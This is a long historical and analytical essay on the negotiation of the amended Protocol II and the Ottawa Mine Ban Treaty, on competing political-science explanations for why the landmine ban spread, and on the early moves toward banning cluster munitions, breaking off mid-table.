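The January session produced a framework for a deal, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (1996). On 3 May the conference adopted an amended Protocol II by consensus. The closing statements in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996) were mostly apologetic. Mexico's delegate regretted that the conference had not adopted the ban that his country and 34 others had proposed. Ireland's delegate said the text was the most obtainable by consensus at the time.

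Besides the consensus rule, a ban faced a lack of support. The conference's president, the Swedish diplomat Johan Molander, said that a growing number of members favoured a ban but that a majority probably did not. *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (2010) says that nearly half of the 51 states in the final session supported one, so some of Mexico's 34 partners were probably observers. A ban might well have lost a simple majority vote and would have fallen far short of two thirds. The consensus requirement did more damage to the rules that almost everyone accepted than to the proposed ban. Australia's delegate said that a small number of states had made a delay of up to nine years a condition of any agreement.

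### What the amended protocol restricts

The amended protocol limits transfers, covers civil wars and requires anti-personnel mines laid outside fenced, marked and monitored areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. It also made other changes to the rules of 1980:

- In a civil war on a member's territory, the rules bind rebels as well as governments.
- Every anti-personnel mine must contain at least 8 grams of iron in a single piece, enough for a common metal detector to find.
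- Whoever lays mines must clear them when hostilities end.
- Members must punish individuals who seriously violate the protocol, and they meet every year to discuss how it is working.

An army can still make, keep and lay any number of mines that meet these standards. The protocol does not provide for inspections, and members may postpone the standards on detectability and self-destruction for nine years after it enters into force. The Swiss delegate expected entry into force to take two or three years, so these standards might not apply fully until 2007 or 2008. Mexico's delegate objected that making mines detectable helps deminers but does not reduce the number of people injured while the mines are in the ground.

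The protocol also defined anti-personnel mines loosely, as mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The ICRC feared that a government could claim some other primary purpose for what was plainly an anti-personnel mine.

The protocol still had some effect on countries that would never have accepted a ban. China announced at the conference that it would stop exporting anti-personnel mines that fell below the new standards, without waiting for the protocol to enter into force. Pakistan said it had frozen production of one type of scatterable mine and ordered a halt to making undetectable mines. These are the governments' own statements, but they are the best evidence from the conference that a modest agreement could influence states that would not join a ban.

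### Axworthy's invitation

Canada's delegate told the closing session that his government would press for tighter CCW rules while bringing together the states that wanted a ban. The Ottawa meeting took place from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty governments came as full participants, including the United States, Britain and France. Another 24, including Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan, came as observers, and China did not attend.

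Maresca (2009), an ICRC lawyer, records that the conference adopted a declaration committing participants to work for a ban treaty "at the earliest possible date". In his closing speech, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, asked governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign the treaty. Casey-Maslen writes that Axworthy and his staff expected the tradition of consensus in UN disarmament forums to block any progress towards a ban.

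The invitation surprised the governments in the room. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby 1998) is the fullest account of what followed. Both writers had been in the delegation that the ICRC, which was campaigning for a ban, sent to the final negotiations, so they were not neutral observers. They report that the ICBL and the heads of the ICRC and the UN backed Axworthy at once, but that success was far from certain. Only about 50 governments had publicly declared support for a worldwide ban, and diplomats widely regarded the amended protocol as the strictest agreement possible.

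### From the first draft to Brussels

Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks, borrowing from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The core group of committed governments from several regions began to meet informally and plan the negotiations. Three larger meetings followed in 1997.

In Vienna, from 12 to 14 February, 111 governments discussed the draft. The ICRC asked them to remove the word "primarily" from the definition, and opinion was about evenly divided. Austria removed the word from its second draft, dated 14 March, and the most active governments came to accept the change.

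The meeting in Bonn in late April dealt only with verification. Germany and others wanted detailed checks like those in arms control treaties. The ICRC welcomed as much verification as states would accept but did not want the issue to hold up the ban. It pointed out that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons, even though those bans had no verification. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said that countries in Central America were keen to share information because they wanted help with clearance, and that this cooperation would work better than trying to catch violators.

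Some 155 states came to Brussels at the end of June, and 97 of them signed a declaration that sent Austria's third draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo. Between the first draft and the final treaty, the ban itself became stricter and its timetable more generous:

| Subject | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | "Primarily designed" to explode through a person's presence, proximity or contact | "Designed" to do so; anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices remain legal |
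| Destroying stocks | One year, with a possible one-year delay | Four years |
| Clearing mined land | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten years |
| Trying offenders | Any member's courts, for wilful wartime acts that kill or seriously injure | Each member, for people or territory under its control |
| Leaving the treaty | 90 days' notice if events threaten a state's supreme interests | Six months' notice, with no effect until the end of any war the state is then fighting |

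The longer deadlines were meant to attract the countries with the most mines. Clearance there could take decades, and a government was unlikely to join a treaty it was certain to breach. Britain, thinking of the plastic mines in the Falkland Islands, wanted to go further and exempt land of little economic value. The ICRC argued for keeping a fixed deadline and letting states apply for more time, because an open-ended promise would make clearance less urgent.

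### Who could vote at Oslo

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 under Jakob Selebi, a South African ambassador. Norway, as host, had drawn up rules that differed from the CCW's in two important ways.

Only states that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration could vote, though others could attend as observers. The declaration listed a comprehensive ban and the destruction of stockpiles as essential elements of the treaty, so a government had to accept those elements before it could help decide the wording.

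Delegates would settle an issue by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. The Swedish legal website lagen.nu reports that 89 states adopted the final text. If all of them had voted on a disputed point, 60 votes would have carried it and 30 could have blocked it, whereas a single objection could block a proposal under the CCW's practice.

Norway had copied the voting rule for Oslo from the conference that wrote the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and Maslen and Herby describe Oslo as a return to the traditional method. According to *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, an analysis by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, the process was new because like-minded states and campaigners had negotiated a global ban on a major weapon without the UN or the great powers.

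The ICBL took part in discussions of the text as an observer. Governments adopted its proposal for a duty to help survivors return to social and economic life, but it failed to get a clause that would expressly bind rebel groups. Campaigners could criticise governments by name, which the ICRC could not do, but the ICRC had better access to armed forces.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the result was unbalanced. Its majority complained that few delegations included military officers, that campaigners protested against the American position, and that activists had "funded and emboldened" small states such as the Seychelles to embarrass the United States. It gave no evidence for the claim about funding. The complaint about officers is more serious, since a negotiation that admits only supporters of a ban is unlikely to examine closely what armies would lose by it. However, countries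 such as Germany, Britain and Italy had their own armies to consult, and the United States had ample opportunity to make its military case at Oslo.

### The American demands

The Clinton administration stayed out of the drafting until August 1997. Two months earlier, a White House official had said that Senator Leahy's bill to end new deployments of mines undermined American negotiations for a global ban. Leahy replied in the Congressional Record (1997) that other countries were going to sign a treaty in Ottawa "in spite of the United States". Senator Bob Kerrey, a Vietnam veteran, urged Clinton to join the process.

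The American delegation went to Oslo with five demands, which officials called "red lines".

The United States wanted an exemption for forces supporting a UN command that had concluded an armistice, which applied only to Korea. American plans relied on mines to slow a mass infantry attack before it reached Seoul, a city of 10 million people close to the border. Officials warned that without mines, hundreds of thousands of civilians could die. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded an American corps in Korea, thought mines had minimal military value there. He also thought that scattering them in the path of an invasion would endanger refugees and slow American counter-attacks.

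Delegates discussed the exemption for Korea at length and refused it. Granting it would have made it harder to refuse other governments with dangerous borders. Delegates also rejected another state's request to use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

The Pentagon also wanted to keep the containers of mixed anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines that it had defended against Leahy's moratorium on use. The air force's Gator bomb, for example, carried 72 anti-vehicle mines and 22 anti-personnel ones. According to modelling by the Joint Chiefs, an enemy needed nearly ten times as long to breach an anti-vehicle minefield if it also contained anti-personnel mines. The draft treaty already allowed anti-handling devices, and the Americans argued that the anti-personnel mines served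 the same purpose. The draft defined an anti-handling device as one attached to or placed under an anti-vehicle mine, and they proposed extending this to devices "near" the mine.

No other government accepted the argument, not even Australia or South Korea. The Senate committee's majority, which opposed the treaty, also called the argument "diplomatically untenable", because the United States had counted the same mines as anti-personnel mines in its own export ban. Late in the conference, the US delegation weakened its proposal further by dropping the requirement that the mines self-destruct. As the committee pointed out, any army could then have packed hundreds of long-lived anti-personnel mines into a container with a single anti-vehicle mine.

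The United States first proposed that the treaty enter into force only after 60 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and at least three quarters of the historic producers and users of mines. This would have let Russia or China keep the treaty from taking effect. The United States then asked for the right to postpone the bans on use and stockpiling for up to nine years after entry into force, which would have meant until 2008. Delegates considered a general transition period but dropped the idea when it became clear that the version under discussion would not get the United States to join soon.

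The United States wanted any state to be able to withdraw from the treaty when its supreme interests were at risk, even during a war. Austria's first draft had allowed something close to this. Other governments objected that a state would be most tempted to withdraw during a war, when the ban mattered most. Mexico proposed following the first 1977 protocol, which delays a withdrawal until the fighting ends, and the conference adopted a version of that rule.

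Verification was the only demand on which the Americans had some success. With Germany, they obtained more detailed reporting and clearer procedures for fact-finding missions.

Near the end of the talks, the US delegation dropped its request for a Korean exemption and relied on the nine-year delay, which would have let the United States keep mines in Korea during that period. The delegation withdrew when the conference refused its last proposals. Clinton said there was a line he could not cross, "the safety and security of our men and women in uniform". Axworthy said the states at Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

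### The Conference on Disarmament

The administration had preferred from the start to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, because Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran would take part only where they could block a decision. Officials pointed out that more than half of the conference's 61 members had not committed to signing the Ottawa treaty, and that those countries accounted for at least half of the world's past mine activity. The administration planned to seek an export ban first and a comprehensive ban later.

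The Conference never produced a treaty on mines, and in 1997 it spent most of its time arguing about nuclear weapons. It appointed a coordinator on mines, John Campbell of Australia, who found most support for starting with exports, imports and transfers. But the United States was divided even on that step. The Senate committee's majority insisted that an export ban exempt self-destructing mines, while the administration's moratorium covered them. Some governments that had signed the Ottawa treaty saw the Conference as a way to reach states that had not signed, and others feared that work there would divert effort.

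### A full ban or a wider treaty

The Senate committee's majority made the fullest case for a weaker agreement. It argued that a treaty without most of the major producers and users was not a worldwide ban, but that the amended protocol would bind Russia and China to rules they might follow. It also thought the treaty banned the wrong mines, because it outlawed ones that expired in four hours but allowed long-lived anti-vehicle mines whose anti-handling devices could kill a civilian years later.

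According to the committee, South Korea's government wanted to replace about a million hand-laid, long-lived mines with American artillery-delivered mines that destroyed themselves after four hours. The American export moratorium prevented the sale, so South Korea kept the old mines. If war came, a ban on all anti-personnel mines could leave more mines in the ground than a ban on long-lived ones alone.

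The ICRC answered the first argument with historical examples. Some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, yet most states came to observe both. Boutros-Ghali answered the second argument when he told the CCW conference that no mechanism could make such a random weapon legitimate. A full ban is also easier to police. Anyone who finds a newly laid anti-personnel mine in a member's territory has evidence of a breach, whereas under the CCW protocol an investigator must also establish the mine's type and reliability and whether soldiers were guarding the area.

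Supporters of a ban could accept that mines were useful. The committee's minority quoted Jody Williams of the ICBL as saying, "Nobody in their right mind denies the utility of land mines." The minority compared mines with poison gas, which the United States had renounced even though it might also save American lives on occasion.

The criticism of anti-vehicle mines is fair, and delegates knew it. Several insisted that a mine with a device that an innocent touch would set off was an anti-personnel mine, but the treaty's text does not settle the point. The committee's explanation for the exemption, that Austria wanted to keep selling such devices, is less convincing because the wording came from a German statement at the CCW conference that the United States itself had joined.

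Concessions at Oslo would probably have brought in at most one major power, the United States. China had told the CCW conference that mines remained an effective means of self-defence, and neither it nor Russia offered to join a treaty with an exception for Korea. Even if the United States had signed, it might not have ratified the treaty, because ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and most members of the Foreign Relations Committee supported the decision not to sign. To get the American signature, the other governments would have had to accept exceptions that any army could use.

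The treaty also left the weaker amended protocol in place. The treaty's preamble welcomes the protocol and urges states to ratify it. Maslen and Herby saw the protocol as the minimum standard for countries that kept using mines.

### What the treaty requires

The UN Mine Action Service's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* reproduces the treaty's 22 articles in full. The ban in Article 1 applies in all circumstances, including both war and peace. It also covers developing the mines and helping or encouraging anyone else to do what the treaty prohibits.

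The treaty's ban on helping others with prohibited activities caused difficulties for America's allies. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that its soldiers could still serve in a UN operation where a non-member used mines. The conference had refused an American request to exempt foreign-owned mines on a member's territory, which left the status of American stocks in Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway and Spain open to dispute.

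The other main provisions are as follows:

- **Training (Article 3).** Members may keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" to develop and teach methods of detection and clearance. Italy wanted a fixed limit but could not get one. Several states declared that one or two thousand mines would do.
- **Stockpiles (Article 4).** Members must destroy all other stocks within four years of the treaty's entry into force for them.
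- **Clearance (Article 5).** Members must clear all mined areas under their jurisdiction or control within ten years, and fence and mark them in the meantime. A majority of members can grant an extension of up to ten years, and can renew it.
- **Assistance (Article 6).** Members "in a position to do so" must help with clearance, the destruction of stocks and the care of survivors. The treaty sets no amounts.
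- **Reports (Article 7).** Each member must report its stocks, mined areas and progress to the UN within 180 days, and then every year.
- **Compliance (Article 8).** If a member fails to answer a question about its conduct satisfactorily, a majority of members can send up to nine experts to investigate for up to 14 days. The members can then ask it to correct a breach, but the treaty provides no penalty if it refuses.
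- **National law (Article 9).** Members must prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction, which in principle includes rebels.

Article 19 prohibits reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins. Several governments tried at Oslo to delete this article or to add an exception for wartime. Earlier national measures had left governments much more freedom. When Portugal announced its moratorium on production and stockpiling in 1996, for example, it kept the right to reverse the decision in exceptional circumstances.

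A member can still leave the treaty. Under Article 20 it must give its reasons to the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that wants to be able to use mines against an invasion therefore has to give notice at least six months before the fighting starts. This timing became urgent for Russia's neighbours after 2022.

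### Signature and entry into force

Delegates adopted the text on 18 September 1997, slightly ahead of schedule. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, according to the treaty's website (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2017). Canada and Mauritius also ratified it there, as did Ireland, which had taken almost fourteen years to ratify the CCW.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. That number was a compromise between the ICRC, which pointed out that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two, and governments that wanted more than 40 because of the risks to their security. Eleven states had ratified the treaty by the end of April 1998, and the fortieth did so that September. It entered into force on 1 March 1999. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada's Library of Parliament calls this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral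 arms treaty.

Before the ceremony, the Arms Control Association calculated that nearly three quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem. But Angola, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, which were among the most heavily mined countries in the world, were also preparing to sign. The states that did not sign included the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Finland and both Koreas.

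## Explanations of why the mine ban spread

When Lloyd Axworthy invited governments back to Ottawa in October 1996, about 50 of them had publicly supported a worldwide ban on anti-personnel mines. Fourteen months later, 122 signed a treaty banning them. Some political scientists attribute this speed to persuasion, with campaigners changing what governments considered acceptable and governments then putting pressure on one another. Others think the ban spread because most signatories gave up very little. If persuasion was the main cause, campaigners might succeed again with a weapon that armies value more, but the mine ban is a poor guide to such cases if states joined because they had little to lose.

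### The norm cascade model

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of persuasion. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, and divides a norm's life into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

During emergence, a few committed people persuade governments to adopt a new rule. These "norm entrepreneurs" need an organisation to work from, and they have to make a familiar practice look wrong. Henry Dunant, who helped to found the Red Cross, for example, had to convince commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Many norms never get beyond this stage. Once enough governments accept the rule, a cascade begins. The rule's supporters press other governments with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Latecomers join to improve their standing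 with their own citizens, to fit in with similar states, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. After internalisation, people follow the rule without debating it.

Women's suffrage is the model's main quantitative example. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, some did so without such pressure. This change is better evidence of a cascade than the faster adoption, because a shared shock can also make many countries change at once. The Second World War fell in this period, and many states wrote new constitutions after it.

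Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it, and that it also needs the support of "critical" states. These are states whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose, or states with unusual moral authority. For landmines, they place the tipping point in May 1997, when 60 states supported a ban. The critical states they name are Britain and France, which had both produced mines, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

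### Does the threshold predict anything?

The number of supporters depends on what counts as support. The shares below are of 193 countries.

| Date | Measure of support | States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Called for an international ban | 24 | 12% |
| October 1996 | Had publicly declared support for a worldwide ban | about 50 | 26% |
| November 1996 | Sponsored the UN resolution urging a treaty | 84 | 44% |
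| May 1997 | Supported the ban, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count | 60 | 31% |
| June 1997 | Signed the Brussels Declaration | 97 | 50% |
| December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 122 | 63% |
| March 1999 | Had ratified the treaty | 65 | 34% |

The ban passed the one-third mark six months before the supposed tipping point if measured by sponsorship at the UN, and almost two years after it if measured by ratification. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December 1997, but 122 signed it and only three ratified it. In a footnote, they suggest using a treaty's entry into force to mark the point of critical mass. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *How does a country join the Mine Ban Treaty* dates entry into force to 1 March 1999, so by this measure the tipping point came well after the cascade it was supposed to start.

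The diplomatic calendar explains part of the growth from 60 supporters to 122 in seven months. Only governments that endorsed the Brussels Declaration could vote at Oslo, which gave them a reason to endorse it by a particular date. The treaty did not open for signature until December. Britain changed its policy after an election. Any of these could have produced a sudden rise that looks like a cascade, even if no government was imitating another.

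The CCW, by comparison, had 57 members at the end of 1995, about 30 percent of all states, after fifteen years. Membership then grew by fewer than three states a year and had reached 125 by 2022. This slow growth does not contradict the hypothesis, because Finnemore and Sikkink treat a third as roughly the minimum for a cascade, not a guarantee of one. But it shows that campaigners who have just reached a third have little basis for predicting whether a cascade will follow.

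The idea of critical states has a similar weakness. Non-signatories held more than 225 million of the world's roughly 250 million stockpiled mines, according to figures quoted in Bae's master's thesis, *Security and Human Rights in Conflict* (University of Georgia, 2003). If critical states are those without which the goal is compromised, then the United States, Russia and China were critical, yet the norm spread without them. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a cascade needs only some of the critical states. Without a rule for how many, an observer can decide which ones mattered only after seeing the result. They admit that nobody could yet predict when a norm would tip. For landmines, the threshold is therefore only a loose description of what happened.

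Other parts of the model are more useful. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the reasons governments give, and treat changes in conduct as a separate question. In 1990 no army had to explain why it needed mines, but the United States later explained repeatedly why it needed them in Korea. It would hardly have done so if nobody had thought mines objectionable.

### Campaigners and the burden of proof

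Richard Price's article *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) covers the emergence stage in more detail. He credits the ban to campaigners working across borders, who used four techniques. They spread information about mine injuries, which turned a military matter into a humanitarian one. They built a network that could lobby many governments at once. They "grafted" the ban onto rules that governments already accepted, such as the protection of civilians and the prohibition of poison gas. Finally, they reversed the burden of proof.

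Price had already studied chemical weapons and concluded that they were no more terrible than many others. As Finnemore and Sikkink report, he thought the weapons' association with poison, which was already forbidden, had helped sustain the ban on them. On this view, a campaign depends on finding a suitable older rule. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink put more weight on the harm itself, arguing that campaigns spread most easily when they concern bodily injury to innocent people and the chain from cause to injury is short. This would help explain why the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded internationally, while a temperance movement with many of the same organisers did not. Landmines fit both explanations, so the mine ban is not evidence for one over the other.

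The most important reason the mine ban spread was probably that the campaign reversed the burden of proof. Ordinarily, anyone who wants to ban a weapon has to show that armies can do without it, but the campaign demanded that armies show why they needed mines. Blagden had found few records of what mines achieved in battle, and this lack of evidence now counted against keeping mines, when ordinarily it would have made a ban harder to justify.

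This technique failed in the United States, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered the demand with casualty estimates and war plans for Korea. The American campaign had considerable political support, and 60 senators had sponsored a bill against new deployments. Bae argues that studies of campaigners concentrate on the countries that signed and so cannot explain why more than 50 others did not. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, accepts that campaigners and like-minded governments brought about the weapons treaties. But he points out that every state was exposed to the same global pressure, so that pressure cannot explain why some joined quickly, some late and some never.

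Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns on issues from landmines to nuclear weapons and concluded that activists need a high degree of uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. The landmine campaign had all four. The uncertainty extended to basic facts, such as how many mines were in the ground and what armies would lose without them. Krause calls his assessment preliminary, and his conditions are broad enough that one could find them in most successful campaigns in hindsight.

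Charli Carpenter gives a more specific explanation in her work, including the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), on why activist networks take up some problems and neglect others that seem as serious. She focuses on the best-connected organisations. When one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups and donors treat it as legitimate, and when it declines to do so, the issue usually makes no progress. Human Rights Watch helped to found the landmine campaign, and the ICRC called for a ban in 1994, so the ban had the support of two such organisations early on. Her argument explains which weapons come to governments' attention, but not what governments do next.

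Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) compares the Mine Ban Treaty with the International Criminal Court. It argues that even when the strongest states stay out, a treaty can change the standard by which governments judge one another, including those that never joined. A legal text makes the standard precise, and regular meetings give members occasions to apply it. If Bower is right, non-members should have moved towards the Mine Ban Treaty's rules after 1999 without being bound by them.

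### What the joiners gave up

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading much into the fact that states usually obey their treaties. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments tend to sign shallow treaties, which are easy to obey, so a high rate of compliance may show only that members chose obligations they were already meeting. They also argued that deep agreements need some means of punishing cheats. They wrote before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, but their argument applies naturally to it because it provides no penalties.

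There is plenty of evidence that many members of the mine ban treaty gave up little. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that most signatories had no stock of mines when they ratified. According to Bae, a 1994 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US defence secretary concluded that mines had some marginal use in static defence but would probably do American forces more harm than good on the offensive.

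Drezner may be right, but there were many exceptions. Bae quotes an estimate that at least 104 countries held stocks of mines, and counts 136 of 193 countries as signatories before March 1999. Even if all 57 of the others had mines, at least 47 signatories, about a third, must have had them too. Italy alone destroyed more than 7 million mines.

A country that gave up a large stock of mines did not necessarily sacrifice much, because some armies wanted to get rid of old mines. Comparing the number of mines an army planned to keep with the number it kept would show how much the treaty changed a member's plans. Such plans are rarely on record, but Belgium's partly are. Its army had meant to keep 120,000 mines, and parliament forced it to give up most of them, though through a national law rather than the treaty.

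The selection argument also does not easily explain why the most heavily mined countries joined. Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique accepted a ten-year deadline for clearance at a time when removing one mine could cost $1,000 or more. Bae expected such costs to discourage poor countries from signing. The treaty's promise of assistance probably offset these costs, and a government could also sign without intending to comply. Angola apparently kept laying mines after it signed.

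The CCW is also a problem for the selection argument. It requires much less of its members than the Mine Ban Treaty does, so it should have attracted more states if they simply preferred undemanding obligations. Yet Karlas counts 125 members for the CCW and 164 for the Mine Ban Treaty, out of 197 states able to join. Undemanding obligations made joining easy, but governments also needed a reason to join. The mine ban probably gave them one because joining brought praise and staying out brought criticism, whereas few people noticed whether a government joined the CCW.

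Some middle powers may have supported the ban to raise their international standing. Canada, Norway, Austria and Belgium could lead negotiations on mines but not on nuclear weapons. This explanation is partly a version of Finnemore and Sikkink's, since they expect states that are insecure about their international status to adopt new norms most eagerly. It fits the core group better than the states that merely signed, because a government gains prestige by hosting a conference or drafting a treaty but gets little from signing beyond relief from criticism.

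### Statistical studies of who joined

Bae tested these explanations on 193 countries. His outcome was whether each had signed the treaty before 1 March 1999, and he used a logit model, which estimates how a set of factors changes the probability of a yes-or-no result. He measured security concerns in four ways:

- **Self-defence:** military spending as a share of national income.
- **Borders:** the length of frontier shared with a rival, a country fought since the Second World War, or a state on the other side of the divide between communism and democracy.
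- **Regime:** the number of years since the last change of political system.
- **Troops abroad:** the number of soldiers stationed in other countries.

He also included civil liberties, arms exports, national income per person and alliances with major powers. Because mines are cheap, he expected giving them up to be harder for a poor country than for a rich one facing the same threat, so he let the effect of each measure of security vary with income.

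Concerns about self-defence, borders and troops abroad made countries less likely to sign. Poorer countries gave more weight to self-defence and borders. Economic interests and human rights did not determine whether countries signed. Bae concluded that agreements between hostile neighbours would lead more of the remaining states to join, by reducing the threats that made them want mines.

The result supports the view that states joined when doing so required little sacrifice, but the measures are rough. A few countries with very large deployments, above all the United States, could account for much of the finding on troops abroad. Bae describes human rights concerns as neither necessary nor sufficient for joining, but they could still have made a difference. Signing is also a weaker test of commitment than ratifying.

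Karlas studied ratification over a longer period, using survival analysis to estimate how quickly states ratified the CCW, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. He argues that democracies join sooner, as do states in regions where many others have joined, and that external threats delay or prevent ratification. He expects these effects to vary with how much security members give up under each treaty.

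Bae and Karlas agree about threats but differ on domestic politics. One possible reason is that authoritarian governments can sign a treaty as easily as democratic ones, and the two differ only when a parliament or public expects them to follow through. The regional effect could come from peer pressure, as in a cascade. But neighbours also tend to face similar threats, and a country whose neighbours have destroyed their mines may have less need of its own.

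Uppsala University (2026) analyzed why states that sign treaties often fail to ratify them. Its most confident finding was that a treaty's design poorly predicts whether signatories ratify it. The analysis could not show what does matter, though earlier research and individual cases pointed to domestic politics, such as the US Senate's high bar for ratification. If the finding about design holds for mines, the longer deadlines that delegates accepted at Oslo may have done little for ratification, though they could still have attracted signatures.

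### Does joining change behaviour?

States that have stopped using mines are more likely to join the Mine Ban Treaty, so comparing members with non-members cannot show whether the treaty itself restrained anyone. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues studied civil wars to address this problem. Rebels cannot join the treaty, but since 2000 the organisation Geneva Call has invited them to sign a parallel "deed of commitment". It bans the use, production and transfer of mines and allows Geneva Call to check compliance.

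In Gleditsch and colleagues' model, a government weighs the military loss from giving up mines against its reputation. If that loss is 5 and the benefit of signing first is 3, the government does not sign. If the rebels then sign, it faces criticism for lagging behind them. They assume the harm from this criticism is twice the original benefit, or 6. Signing late earns no praise, but it avoids this harm at a loss of only 5, so the government now signs. Once it has signed, it complies only if the expected penalty for being caught exceeds the military loss.

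By 2009, rebels in seven countries had signed before their governments did. The governments of Iraq and Sudan had since joined the treaty, but those of Burma, India, Iran, Morocco and Somalia had not. This is weak support for the idea that rebels can shame a government into joining, particularly because Iraq joined only after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

In a simple comparison, governments that had joined the treaty were less likely to use mines, but the difference disappeared once Gleditsch and colleagues accounted for how governments' and rebels' decisions to sign affected each other. For rebels, signing appeared to have a restraining effect only after this adjustment. Peace Science Digest, summarizing research on the same question, reports that governments that had used mines before were more likely to use them again.

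The result for governments fits the selection argument. But it comes only from countries where Geneva Call was active, which tend to be places where armed groups use mines and both sides have the most to gain from them. Even if the treaty did not restrain governments there, it could have led countries at peace to destroy stocks they would otherwise have kept. The result for rebels also suggests that a public promise can change conduct without the threat of legal punishment.

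### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the explanations predict that peaceful countries with few mines would join and that threatened countries would hesitate, so those cases say little about which is right. More telling evidence would look like this:

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm cascade | States without a domestic campaign joined soon after similar states did | The timing followed conferences and elections, whatever other states had done |
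| Campaigning | Cabinet papers show ministers overruling an army that could not justify its mines | Countries with strong campaigns joined no sooner than comparable ones without |
| Leading organisations | Equally harmful weapons attracted no campaign until a major organisation took them up | Small groups won a ban without such backing |
| Treaties without great powers | Non-members gave up useful mines and cited the treaty's standard | Their conduct changed only when their military needs did |
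| Low cost and selection | Members had already stopped buying and laying mines, and left when they faced a serious threat | Members destroyed mines they had planned to keep, then fought without them |
| Standing | The leading governments sought similar roles on unrelated issues | They accepted the same costs where nobody was watching |

Members that come under threat after joining provide the hardest test. A government that has internalised the ban should not seriously consider laying mines again, even with a hostile army on its border, while one that joined because mines seemed unnecessary should reconsider as soon as they seem useful. The encyclopedia entry *Ottawa Treaty* now lists states that have withdrawn separately, so at least some members never came to take the ban for granted.

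## National cluster munition bans, 2006–2008

The Mine Ban Treaty left cluster munitions legal. For several years after 1997, most governments and many campaigners thought the way to reduce unexploded submunitions was to make them more reliable. Wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Lebanon weakened that view. In 2006 Belgium banned cluster munitions and Norway suspended their use, four years before a treaty required any state to give them up.

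### From better weapons to a ban

NATO aircraft dropped about 295,000 submunitions in the 1999 Kosovo war, and the US-led coalition used about 1.9 million in Iraq in 2003, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon*. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a Norwegian-funded history of the later treaty, reports that American and British forces in Iraq repeatedly fired cluster munitions at positions in residential neighbourhoods, often with nobody watching where they landed.

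British artillery fired 102,802 M85 submunitions in Iraq. Commanders assumed that 0.74 percent would fail, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who served there under British command remembered finding two to four duds from each shell of 49 submunitions, a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent. He had kept no systematic count, so his recollection cast doubt on the official figure but did not disprove it.

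Campaigners disagreed about whether to call for a ban. When they launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague in November 2003, the Dutch foreign minister told them that "the world needs better cluster bombs". The coalition wanted only a moratorium until governments had resolved the humanitarian problems. Human Rights Watch, one of its leading members, was not ready to call for a ban, arguing that users had yet to apply the existing law properly. Rae McGrath, who had founded the Mines Advisory Group, objected in 2004 that armies had used the weapon for decades without reducing its failure rate. He also thought that a weapon scattered over a wide area would be indiscriminate even if every submunition exploded. Handicap International called for a ban in February 2005, before the coalition did.

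CCW members had meanwhile agreed on a protocol about clearing all types of unexploded munitions, but it contained no rules specific to cluster munitions.

### What Israel fired into Lebanon

Israel and Hezbollah fought for 34 days in July and August 2006. Israel did not publish how many cluster munitions it used, so the UN's mine clearance centre in southern Lebanon built an estimate from press reports, and Human Rights Watch added what Israeli reservists had told it:

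| Component | Basis | Submunitions |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells | Press report of 160,000 shells; the UN assumed that 10 to 20 percent were cluster shells with 88 submunitions each | 1.4–2.8 million |
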